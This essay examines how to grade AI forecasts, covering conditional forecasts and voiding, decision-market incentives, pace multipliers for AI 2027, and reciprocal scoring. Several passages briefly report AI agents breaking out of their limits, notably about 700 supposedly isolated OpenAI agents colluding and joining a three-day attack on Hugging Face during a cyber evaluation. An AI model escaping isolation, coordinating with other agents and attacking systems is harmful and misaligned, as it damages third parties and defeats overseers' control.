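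The automation of AI research, which Redwood Research considers the easiest test to settle, is easy to settle mainly for people who work at AI companies. If a company kept its best system for internal use, its employees could know that the forecast had come true months before any outside grader had the evidence to confirm it.

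## Forecasts that depend on a condition

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds. If the condition fails, graders usually void the forecast and don't score it. Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, follow the same convention. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives the example of a contract that costs 12 cents. If the condition fails, the buyer gets the 12 cents back.

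Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if development runs at full speed and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and gives full speed itself 40%. The overall probability is then

$$0.4\times0.5+0.6\times0.2=0.32.$$

The milestone doesn't arrive. The Brier score now depends on which of these numbers the grader uses.

| What the grader does | Probability | Brier score |
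|---|---|---|
| Finds that the condition held | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ignores the condition and uses the overall probability | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Finds that the condition failed, and voids the full-speed forecast | none | none |
| Finds that the condition failed, and uses the forecast for slower development | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The grader must leave a void forecast out of the average. If the grader entered it as zero, it would count as a perfect score, and forecasters could improve their records by attaching conditions that rarely hold.

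Voiding doesn't in itself tempt anyone to lie. If the condition has a chance $c$ of holding, a forecaster who believes $p$ and states $q$ expects a penalty of

$$c\left[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\right],$$

which is still smallest at $q=p$. But this assumes that $c$ doesn't depend on the number stated, and that the grader rules on the condition without looking at the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to ten events and only five happen. The average Brier score is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. If a sympathetic grader then decides that the condition had failed for four of the five misses, six forecasts remain and their average is 0.14.

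### A government project without AGI

Aschenbrenner's argument for a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 depends on a condition, although the forecast itself sounds unconditional. In *The Project*, the government acts after leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close, probably persuaded in part by a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own. He compares this to the atomic bomb, which the US government committed to building once a majority of scientists believed it was within reach. He also states a condition explicitly, writing that "if we are at all right about what we think we are building", it will end up as a government project in some form, and he treats only the timing as uncertain.

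So there are two claims to grade, and at the end of 2028 they could receive different verdicts.

| Situation at the end of 2028 | "By 27/28" | "If AGI is near, the government takes over" |
|---|---|---|
| AGI near, government project | Right | Right |
| AGI near, no project | Wrong | Wrong |
| AGI not near, government project | Right | Void |
| Neither | Wrong | Void |

If neither happens, the dated claim is wrong, because Aschenbrenner stated it without a condition and a reader could reasonably have planned around it. But that outcome doesn't support sceptics who think Washington would leave AGI to private companies even if it were close. For illustration, suppose Aschenbrenner had given a 40% chance that AGI would be near by 2028, a 90% chance of a project if it was, and no chance of one otherwise (the numbers are not his). His overall forecast would be 36%, and it would score 0.13 if neither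 happened. That outcome would not test the 90%, which is the part about how governments behave.

It is also unclear whether the condition is that AGI is near or that officials believe it is. AGI could be near without officials noticing, and Aschenbrenner allows that the government may not realise what is happening until AI progress is already exploding. Officials could also become convinced that AGI was near when it wasn't. His precedents, Covid and the atomic bomb, are about governments reacting to a threat once they see it, so official belief seems the better condition to test. A grader could look for evidence of it in budget requests and congressional testimony.

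The more loosely a project is defined, the more easily one could happen without AGI. Aschenbrenner would accept a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government, set up through defence contracts. A lenient grader might even accept the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for AI in science. Aschenbrenner also predicts that the leading labs will merge, at least nominally by choice, and that Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power. Those events would be much harder to confuse with ordinary industrial policy.

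### As fast as is technically feasible

In August 2026, AI Futures Project attached a very broad condition to its forecasts, which now describe what will happen "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". The team acknowledges that it had been unclear about this before. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the authors hadn't thought much about the matter and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. This complicates comparison with the team's earlier medians.

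One of the forecasts concerns an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, gives a 60% chance that one will exist by January 2030. If none exists by then, he gets a Brier score of 0.36 if development ran as fast as was feasible, and no score if it didn't.

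Taken literally, the condition would almost never hold, because every company limits its spending, tests its products and obeys some laws. The team's model includes expected trends in computing power, so "technically feasible" can't mean feasible with an unlimited budget. The condition presumably refers to deliberate slowdowns, but the only example AI Futures Project gives is government intervention.

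OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own work in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

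Whatever part earlier warnings played in these decisions, the companies could have kept training and chose not to, which on a plain reading breaks the condition. But there is a good argument that the condition still holds. OpenAI acted after its agents had broken out of their limits, and Halstead himself thinks "epistemics and alignment" might be the bottleneck for an automated coder. If so, the time a company spends making its agents trustworthy is part of the fastest feasible route, because it can't replace its engineers with agents it doesn't trust on its own network.

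A pause of a few weeks would make little difference to a forecast for 2030 even if it stopped all training, and the summer pauses did not. If one company pauses and a rival takes the lead, the date at which the *leading* company has an automated coder may hardly move. Voiding the forecast because of the summer pauses would therefore be unreasonable. OpenAI's September pause could matter more, because it had no announced end date.

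A grader could also extend the deadline instead of voiding the forecast. If the pauses at the leading company came to ten weeks in total, a deadline of January 2030 would move to mid-March 2030. This works for pauses that only delay everything, but less well for a long slowdown in which researchers leave or investors lose interest.

AI Futures Project doesn't say who decides whether the condition was met. The companies know best how much a pause delayed them, but they have their own reasons to exaggerate or understate the delay. The forecasters know what they meant, but would benefit from voiding a miss. Whoever decides that the condition failed should void the forecast even if the event happened. If an automated coder arrives by 2030 despite a long slowdown, it seems fair to count a hit, since it would presumably have arrived at full speed too. If it doesn't arrive, it seems fair to void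 the forecast, since nobody knows what full speed would have produced. But under both rules, a forecast whose condition failed could count as a hit and never as a miss.

### A prediction that is also advice

Narayanan and Kapoor's view is also conditional, because they offer it as advice as well as a prediction. They write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that human choices could lead to radically different futures, even the one in *AI 2027*, and that many limits to the power of AI systems "are (and should be)" external to those systems. A grader can check whether these limits exist now, but whether they still exist in ten years will depend partly on whether governments and professions agree that they should.

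If a government abolished most of these limits and AI then transformed its economy within a few years, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call their forecast void for that country. If the government kept the limits and AI spread slowly, the forecast would be right, but it would provide little evidence about how fast AI spreads without them.

To separate the part of a forecast that depends on advice from the rest, a scorer can ask which limits someone has to maintain. Narayanan and Kapoor cite malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as guardrails against careless use of AI by doctors. A forecast that AI will spread slowly in medicine is conditional on those rules staying in place. If a country allowed chatbots to prescribe drugs without a doctor, its hospitals would no longer count in testing the forecast.

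Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. They also cite a survey in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Habits like these persist without any policy to maintain them. If these figures had risen sharply, Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't have blamed anyone for ignoring their advice, so this part of their thesis can be tested like an ordinary forecast. The evidence is mixed. They concede that GPT-5's automatic model switch dramatically raised the use of thinking models, so a single product change was enough to change at least one slow habit.

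In a footnote, they add that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems improve their own successors. This is a proper conditional forecast, except that they give no probability that the thesis is wrong, either with or without recursive self-improvement.

### When only one option gets tried

Advice about AI strategy usually compares options. The two endings of *AI 2027* compare racing with slowing down, and Aschenbrenner's essays compare private labs with a government project. A country can take only one of the options, so nobody will observe what would have happened under the other.

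*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how this can reward experts for lying. A manager wants to hire one of two software developers, A or B, and runs a market on how likely each is to finish a project on time. The market stands at 60% for A and 80% for B. It pays experts for improving its forecasts, and one expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If this expert honestly corrects the figure for A, the manager still hires B, the forecast for A is void, and the expert earns nothing. The expert can expect to earn more by also claiming, falsely, that B is incompetent. Once B's figure falls below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert can expect a reward for the correction. The expert loses nothing by lying about B, because B isn't hired and the forecast for B is void.

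In the formula for the expected penalty, $c$ was the chance that the condition would hold. Here the expert's forecast changes $c$, so the argument for honesty no longer works. According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm were the first to formalise the problem, in 2010. They proved that no scoring rule keeps the experts in such a market honest if the decision maker simply picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended the result by showing that strict incentives for honesty require every option to have some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts.

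In the proof, two experts agree about every option except one, which has no chance of being chosen. Any report earns both experts the same expected score, since nobody will test the option they disagree about. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other, so no scoring rule can make each expert strictly prefer their own honest forecast.

If every option does have a chance, $d_a$ for option $a$, the grader can restore honesty by dividing the score by that chance. Writing $B_a$ for the Brier score on option $a$, the expert then expects

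$$\sum_a d_a\cdot\frac{1}{d_a}E[B_a]=\sum_a E[B_a],$$

which is what they would expect if the grader could score every option. The score counts double for an option with a 50% chance, and a hundred times for an option with a 1% chance. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who can grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they think is unlikely to be graded, unless it counts for correspondingly more.

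Governments don't choose policies by lottery. Under this method, a president who thought nationalising the AI companies would be a disaster would have to accept, say, a 1% chance of doing it anyway. A smaller chance reduces the danger but raises the weight on the score, and the most the decision maker might have to pay the experts grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

The unpredictability of politics can't replace the lottery. Chen and colleagues note that it's enough for the experts to believe the scoring will be proper, but the grader still needs a number for the weight. If nobody knows whether the chance of nationalisation was 2% or 10%, the grader can't tell whether to multiply the score by 50 or by 10.

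Researchers have found two ways around the requirement, but neither is much use for AI strategy forecasts. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) covers experts who all report at the same time without seeing each other's forecasts. Each expert is then unsure which option will win, and under certain conditions that uncertainty makes the lottery unnecessary. But AI strategists publish openly and answer one another. The other way, from the 2014 article, is to ask a single expert for a recommendation and pay them so that they earn the most by naming the option the decision maker would prefer. This needs no lottery, but a recommendation doesn't include probabilities, so there is no forecast to score.

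Nobody pays Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo according to a scoring rule, but the same problem affects an author's reputation. If a government follows an author's advice, the author's predictions of disaster under the rejected option can never be proved wrong.

### "Likely if" and "would cause"

Even an honest and accurate conditional forecast may be a bad guide to policy. It gives the probability of B if A happens, $P(B\mid A)$, but a policymaker deciding whether to bring A about needs to know how likely B would be as a result, $P(B\mid do(A))$. Dynomight gives the example of a market on nuclear war, conditional on President Trump sending American forces to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of the no-fly zone, but also what the decision revealed about Trump's mood and what else he might do.

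A government AGI project raises the same difficulty. Take some invented numbers:

- China sprints for AGI with a probability of 30%.
- The United States starts a project with a probability of 80% if China sprints and 10% if it doesn't.
- A military clash follows with a probability of 20% if China sprints and 2% if it doesn't, whether or not there is an American project.

The probability of a clash is then about 16% given a project and 4% given none. A forecaster who publishes these two figures is perfectly calibrated. But a senator would be wrong to conclude from them that cancelling the project would make a clash less likely, because in this example the project has no effect on that risk.

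The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets in 1999, thinks the problem is manageable. Dynomight had described a market for choosing between two coins, which pays out if the chosen coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The coin with the higher price is flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. Traders should pay more for B even though A is slightly more likely to land heads, because if someone discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. When Bolton Bailey ran this as an experiment, with the truth about B revealed a day before the market closed, traders bid B far above A.

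Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that these prices are badly biased, but attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. He proposes announcing the time of the decision just before making it, letting people with inside information trade, or deciding at random. If the right moment to decide is uncertain, he would hold a new market before each possible moment and include waiting as an option.

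This could work for a company board, but it doesn't help with essays from 2024 and 2025 about what governments will do in 2027 or 2028, because years of new information, much of it classified, will arrive between the forecast and the decision. These forecasts are best read as claims about which events tend to occur together, and using them as advice requires a separate argument about causes.

### Stating the condition in advance

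Conditional forecasts are still the kind that policymakers need. A legislature deciding whether to slow AI development gets little help from the overall 32% in the example at the start. It wants to compare the 50% with the 20% and ask how much of the difference the slowdown itself would cause. AI Futures Project defends its condition on similar grounds, saying that it is more informative than trying to account for how likely various levels of slowdown are. People who understand how companies train AI models may also have no special insight into Congress, and a condition lets them forecast only what they know about. Even Dynomight wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat the results as sceptically as other observational statistics.

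But a forecaster can keep the condition and still say how likely it is to hold, what they expect if it fails, and how anyone will tell. Halstead's forecast could be rewritten like this: "The condition holds if, before January 2030, no law or company decision stops the leading company's largest training runs for more than 90 days in total. A named outside evaluator will rule on this without considering whether an automated coder exists. I give the condition 50%. I give an automated coder by January 2030 60% if the condition holds and 40% if it doesn't." (Only the 60% is his.)

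Every outcome now has a probability, so none of them leaves the forecaster without a score. Suppose the pauses exceed 90 days and no automated coder arrives. The forecaster gave that combination $0.5\times0.6=0.3$, and the logarithmic score splits into two parts:

$$-\ln 0.3=-\ln 0.5-\ln 0.6\approx0.69+0.51.$$

The forecast about the slowdown gets a penalty of 0.69 and the forecast about the technology gets 0.51, so a grader can judge the two separately.

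## Grading before the deadline has passed

Most of the two camps' forecasts are still open, meaning the deadline hasn't passed and the event hasn't occurred. A grader can't call an open forecast right or wrong. But each month without AGI is some evidence against the forecasters who expect it early, because they put a higher chance on its having arrived by now.

Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 40% chance by the end of 2027, while another gave 2% and 3%. As with Alexander and the imagined sceptic, a year without AGI favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only about 1.2. A second year without AGI raises the ratio to $0.97/0.60$, or about 1.6. An observer who trusted the two equally at the start would then give the second forecaster a 62% chance of having the better view. The 1.6 already includes the 1.2, so multiplying the two ratios would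 count 2026 twice.

The ratio stays small because the bolder forecaster never said that AGI would probably arrive by the end of 2027. For the ratio to reach 10, that forecaster would have had to put the chance above 90%. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, which implies a chance of no more than 50%.

The logarithmic score can handle events that haven't happened yet. Write $F(t)$ for the probability a forecaster gave to the event happening by date $t$. While the forecast is open, the penalty so far is

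$$L(t)=-\ln\bigl(1-F(t)\bigr).$$

The first forecaster's running penalty is 0.22 at the end of 2026 and 0.51 at the end of 2027. The second's is 0.02 and 0.03. If AGI does arrive, the grader replaces the running penalty with $-\ln$ of the probability the forecaster gave to the period in which it arrived. The first forecaster gave 20% to 2027 and the second gave 1%, so if AGI arrived that year, their penalties would be 1.61 and 4.61. Sceptics therefore gain slowly while AGI hasn't arrived, but lose a lot at once if it does. The score stays proper as long as the grader doesn't choose the checking date to suit the outcome.

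To compute it, a grader needs a probability for every date. Only *AI 2027* gives these, for its superhuman coder. To get a factor above 1.6 before 2028, a grader must check how far events have moved along the predicted path.

### How far along the story is

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the team's own scenario before its deadline has passed. The method is to describe a detailed, concrete path for the future, wait, and then check whether events are roughly on that path. If they are, the team estimates how fast events are moving along it and speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match. This estimate, the *pace multiplier*, is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. In February 2026 the team put it at about 65% for the quantitative predictions and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on pace.

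| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome in 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Length of coding task completed 80% of the time | A rising curve | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Its valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | Behind |
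| Speed-up of software research from AI | Rising through the year | About the level assumed for the start | Far behind |
| Computing power | Rising fast | Mostly as predicted | Mostly on pace |

The top score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when *AI 2027* appeared, so the scenario predicted a gain of 13 points. The actual gain was 2.5. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 also overestimated progress, predicting 88% by the end of the year, when the best model reached 81%. But the benchmark has since become a much less useful measure. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, describes an audit that OpenAI published later in February. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model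 that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%, so the scenario's prediction of 85% was close to the practical maximum.

Even a single number, such as OpenAI's valuation, can be scored in different ways. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025. Its valuation reached $500 billion after two months in the story and after six in reality, so progress was 33% as fast as predicted. Lifland gives the team's figure as 44% in a discussion at Steve Newman's newsletter, Second Thoughts. He adds that valuation and revenue together averaged 80%, which implies about 116% for revenue.

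For time horizons, the two multipliers come from two versions of the prediction. Among the curves from the team's timelines model that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, a central one rises at almost exactly the observed speed. The graph that the team published in April 2025 contained an error and showed a faster rise, so actual progress has been only 0.66 times as fast as it predicted. A grader should use the published graph to judge the forecasters on what their readers saw, but the corrected curve to measure how far along the scenario is, since the graph's error has nothing to do with AI.

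The same measure will be harder to use at the end of 2026. If AI progresses at the story's speed, the old model implies that systems will then complete tasks that take people about three working weeks, still at an 80% success rate. The team's newer model implies tasks of about a year. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so those measurements can't distinguish between the two predictions.

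### A starting point that moved

The worst result was for the research speed-up, or *uplift*, which is how much faster a company's software research goes because of AI. *AI 2027* has it reach 1.9 by the end of 2026. The grading put progress at 17% of the predicted pace. In the discussion at Second Thoughts, Lifland wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean a pace of 83%, but he called the number low in the same comment, so he presumably meant 17% of the predicted pace.

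Much of this shortfall comes from a correction to the starting point. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. It told a reader that the scenario was therefore "arguably" graded too harshly. Kokotajlo made the same argument to Newman, saying that the trend rose about as steeply as expected but from a lower starting point.

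As an invented example, suppose the story has uplift rising from 1.15 to 1.40, while real uplift rises from 1.02 to 1.20. Measured from the story's starting point, real uplift has gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.25, a pace of 20%. Measured from its own starting point, it has gained 0.18, a pace of 72%. Kokotajlo is right that 17% is a poor description of the speed. The lower start still matters for the date, because a line that begins lower reaches any given level later.

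Nobody knows uplift precisely. Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding speed-up of 2x at about the time of the grading, and an average of 4x in an April 2026 survey. A later METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Uplift is lower for research as a whole than for coding, because faster coding doesn't provide more chips for experiments.

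### What the weighting does to the date

AI Futures Project gets its 65% by combining the predictions within each category and then combining the categories, which gives between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. Those seven make up 47% of the weight under equal weighting, but would make up 20% as one of five equally weighted categories.

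The team prefers the lower figure because most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and it can track those abilities directly. This is a good reason, and it led the team to the less flattering result. But the choice also changes the later dates in the forecast. In the story, progress from full coding automation to superintelligence lasts through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after April 2025. Dividing 21 and 33 by the multiplier gives the new dates, also in months after April 2025.

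| Multiplier | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58%, lowest figure by category | April 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 65%, the team's headline | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75%, mean of single predictions | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 84%, median of single predictions | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The weighting alone moves the start of the climb by 11 months and its end by about a year and a half. The team also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. After adjusting for that, it moved its own dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

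By the summer of 2026 the team's estimate of the pace had risen to about 75%, and in August it gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the choice of metrics and method. Taken at face value, the rise means that reality moved at 88% of the story's speed between January and July, since nine months at 65% cover 5.9 months of the story and 16 months at 75% cover 12. Some of the rise may come from changes in the grading. In August the team dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had done badly, and the late-2025 computing predictions, and it graded public and internal uplift separately.

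None of these multipliers measures the rivalry between states. In February the team noted that the race between American companies was closer than predicted, with the leader at most two months ahead instead of three to nine. In August it conceded that the mid-2026 chapter, in which China's leadership consolidates the country's AI research, seemed to be wrong, though it found the Chinese models about four months behind, compared with six in the story. Revenue, chips and coding could average 75% even if the political half of the scenario didn't happen at all.

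### Whether the early pace will last

Extrapolating from the multiplier assumes that events follow the scenario's curve, only stretched in time. But progress in the scenario accelerates because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This feedback is weak early on, so the first nine months mostly test the scenario's assumptions about money, chips and human researchers.

A toy model makes the problem visible. Let capability $x$ start at zero and grow at the rate

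$$\frac{dx}{dt}=a+bx,$$

where $a$ is the contribution of human researchers and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. Let both be 1 in the story, with time in years. If reality has 65% of both, the multiplier is 65% forever and the team's method works perfectly. The trouble starts when only one of them is lower. The table gives the stretch of the story that reality has covered, divided by the time that has passed.

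| Reality compared with the story | After 9 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human contribution at 65%, same feedback | 73% | 87% |
| Same human contribution, feedback at 50% | 86% | 69% |

After nine months, the world with weak feedback looks closer to schedule than the other world, but after three years it is well behind and the gap is still widening.

Some of the actual multipliers have already changed. By Lifland's estimate, valuation went from 44% to about on trend within a few months, as the price of the leading companies approached the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026. Revenue was already slightly ahead and moved further ahead. The scenario has the leading company's annualised revenue at $55 billion by the end of 2026, and if Reuters' source was right about Anthropic's $65 billion, Anthropic passed that mark five months early.

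A reader of Newman's newsletter objected that *AI 2027* is really two stories, one in which things continue normally until early 2027 and another in which AI abruptly takes over most white-collar work. The reader argued that success in the first doesn't imply success in the second. "Abruptly" is a little unfair, since the scenario describes a continuous process, but the toy model supports the main point, because good early results are weak evidence about $b$. Uplift, the metric closest to $b$, is the furthest behind and the one nobody can measure well. AI Futures Project itself expected that by the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

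### Two camps that expect the same few years

Even a perfect measurement of the pace would distinguish between the camps less than their reputations suggest. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on the automation of AI research. Over two days, Larsen, Kapoor and the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini looked there for near-term disagreements that both sides held strongly, and were surprised to find none.

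Carlini then brought the two teams together to write a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Both teams agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks gradually and research to speed up only moderately, because each time AI automates one step, another becomes the bottleneck. They also agree that strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. Both teams think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 will probably look basically as it does today. The *AI 2027* team agreed to the last point "only barely", since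 its members' median forecasts by then ranged from 2030 to 2035.

So even the calm early 2029 that everyone expects would do little to settle which camp is right. Suppose, for illustration, that the race camp gives it a 60% chance and the normal-technology camp gives it 98%. Its arrival would then favour the normal-technology camp by a factor of 1.6, no more than the two uneventful years did in the first example.

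*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, explains why better data may not do much to settle the disagreement between people who expect slow AI progress and people who expect fast progress. Each side's assumptions let it explain away contrary evidence. If AI models can't operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expect slow progress see a lack of general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame the software around the model and predict a sudden catch-up. If AI automates more and more research tasks, those who expect slow progress reply that these were the easy ones.

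Two opposing forecasts can predict the same early speed-up. Suppose AI makes half of all research work ten times faster. The whole process then takes $0.5+0.05=0.55$ of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8. On one view, this is the first step towards speed-ups of 10 and 100. On the other, which applies Amdahl's law from computer science, it is almost the end, because the half that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall speed-up to 2 however good the AI gets.

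Newman wrote that the camps' predictions do not diverge until strong AGI. Lifland replied that, taken literally, this would mean no evidence before then, and that he expects a fair amount, though it will need careful interpretation. Newman changed his sentence to say that the predictions don't diverge "much". Lifland worries that people won't change their minds, because no single result will be decisive.

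### Which shared expectations 2026 has strained

Many items in the joint statement can hardly fail. The two teams find it "possible" that AI will saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, matching or beating expert humans on them, and none of their members would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Neither sentence rules anything out. But the first has come true sooner than its wording suggested. It named all three versions of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to resist memorisation. ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the newest version under standard conditions, and 99.9% with context-management features OpenAI had designed. The best score in March was about 0.5%.

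The statement also says that AI before strong AGI won't be able to operate autonomously for long periods. METR's August 2026 investigation of the attack on the AI company Hugging Face provides some evidence against this. During a cyber evaluation in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack that lasted from the 11th to the 13th. This was sustained activity without human direction, though causing damage for three days requires less reliability than doing an employee's job.

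The expectation that recent events challenge most is that AI will not be able to "independently discover new science" by early 2029. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that OpenAI warned that the unchecked ones could contain errors. A grader would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, and whether a model works independently if people choose its problems. The expectation has held up better in biology. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system, but a group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026)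 gave agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

By contrast, the claim that automation speeds up AI research only moderately still looks sound to outside observers. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to a rating that used Anthropic's own models. Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points or so a year since September 2024. The index shows no acceleration so far, though a lag between automation and results could be hiding one.

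### Indicators that arrive earlier

Forecasters can avoid waiting by predicting something that should change before the main event. Toner and colleagues arrange AI research tasks on a ladder, from engineering through conducting experiments and proposing ideas to setting the direction of a research programme. The time AI takes to climb from one rung to the next gives some idea of when it will reach the top. However, they knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs, and progress there may show up only shortly before full automation. Information from inside AI companies, such as the size of the tasks researchers delegate to AI, reflects real work, but it tends to come late and the companies may not share it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes further metrics, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, how researchers spend their time, and incidents in which AI systems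 subvert oversight.

Researchers' impressions are also an indicator. In a July 2026 letter, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies claimed that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. IFP, an American think tank, examined the letter and found empirical support for rapid progress in that direction. The employees see the work first-hand, but they also signed the letter to argue for a policy.

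An indicator can help decide between the camps only if both commit to a probability beforehand. Suppose a race forecaster gives 60% to AI leading at least half of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gives 20%. If it happens, the result favours the race forecaster by 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic by 2 to 1. Either outcome is stronger evidence than two years passing without AGI. But either would be weak evidence about Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, which is better tested by how long industries take to reorganise around a new ability.

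### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes another method, which scores forecasts without using the outcome. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organisers can pay immediately, even for a question about the next century.

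Forecasters who expect the other group to be careful and unbiased have no better guess at its median than their own best guess at the truth. In the paper's model, each forecaster $i$ receives an unbiased but noisy signal $\theta_i$ of the true value $\theta$. The forecaster cares to some degree $\alpha$ about being close to the truth and to some degree $\pi$ about being close to the others' average $\bar f$. The best forecast is then the weighted average

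$$f_i=\frac{\alpha\,E[\theta\mid\theta_i]+\pi\,E[\bar f\mid\theta_i]}{\alpha+\pi}.$$

If the others report their signals honestly, both expectations equal $\theta_i$, so honesty is the best reply.

Careful forecasting is only one of several stable outcomes when forecasters are rewarded for matching each other. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all look it up quickly and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if the other two know that one of them always works hard, they can win only by working hard as well.

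The paper lists four ways in which the method can fail:

- Forecasters who think the other group is biased will shade their answers towards that bias.
- Those with private information will ignore it if they expect the other group to lack it. Large groups help. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5%.
- Forecasters may be lazy and expect the others to be lazy.
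- Friends in different groups may agree on their answers in advance.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues needed questions that did resolve. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast quantities such as Covid cases, oil prices and temperatures at the end of the month. They told one group that $100 prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters by Brier score, another that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments), and a third that the winners would be drawn at random. On a scale where lower is better, the median errors were −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the random draw, and the first two are statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which used the whole range each person gave, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against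 −0.61) but still clearly better than the random draw.

This is good evidence that people forecast about as well when they try to match a careful panel as when they try to match reality. It is weaker evidence for AI strategy, because the panel knew a lot about the kind of question it faced. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, where no panel has a track record. If one group came from the race camp and the other from the normal-technology camp, a good score would mean only that a forecaster understood the other side. Mixed groups would avoid that problem, but the scoring would still reward anyone who predicted a mistake that most of the panel shared.

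### What near-term accuracy says about long-term views

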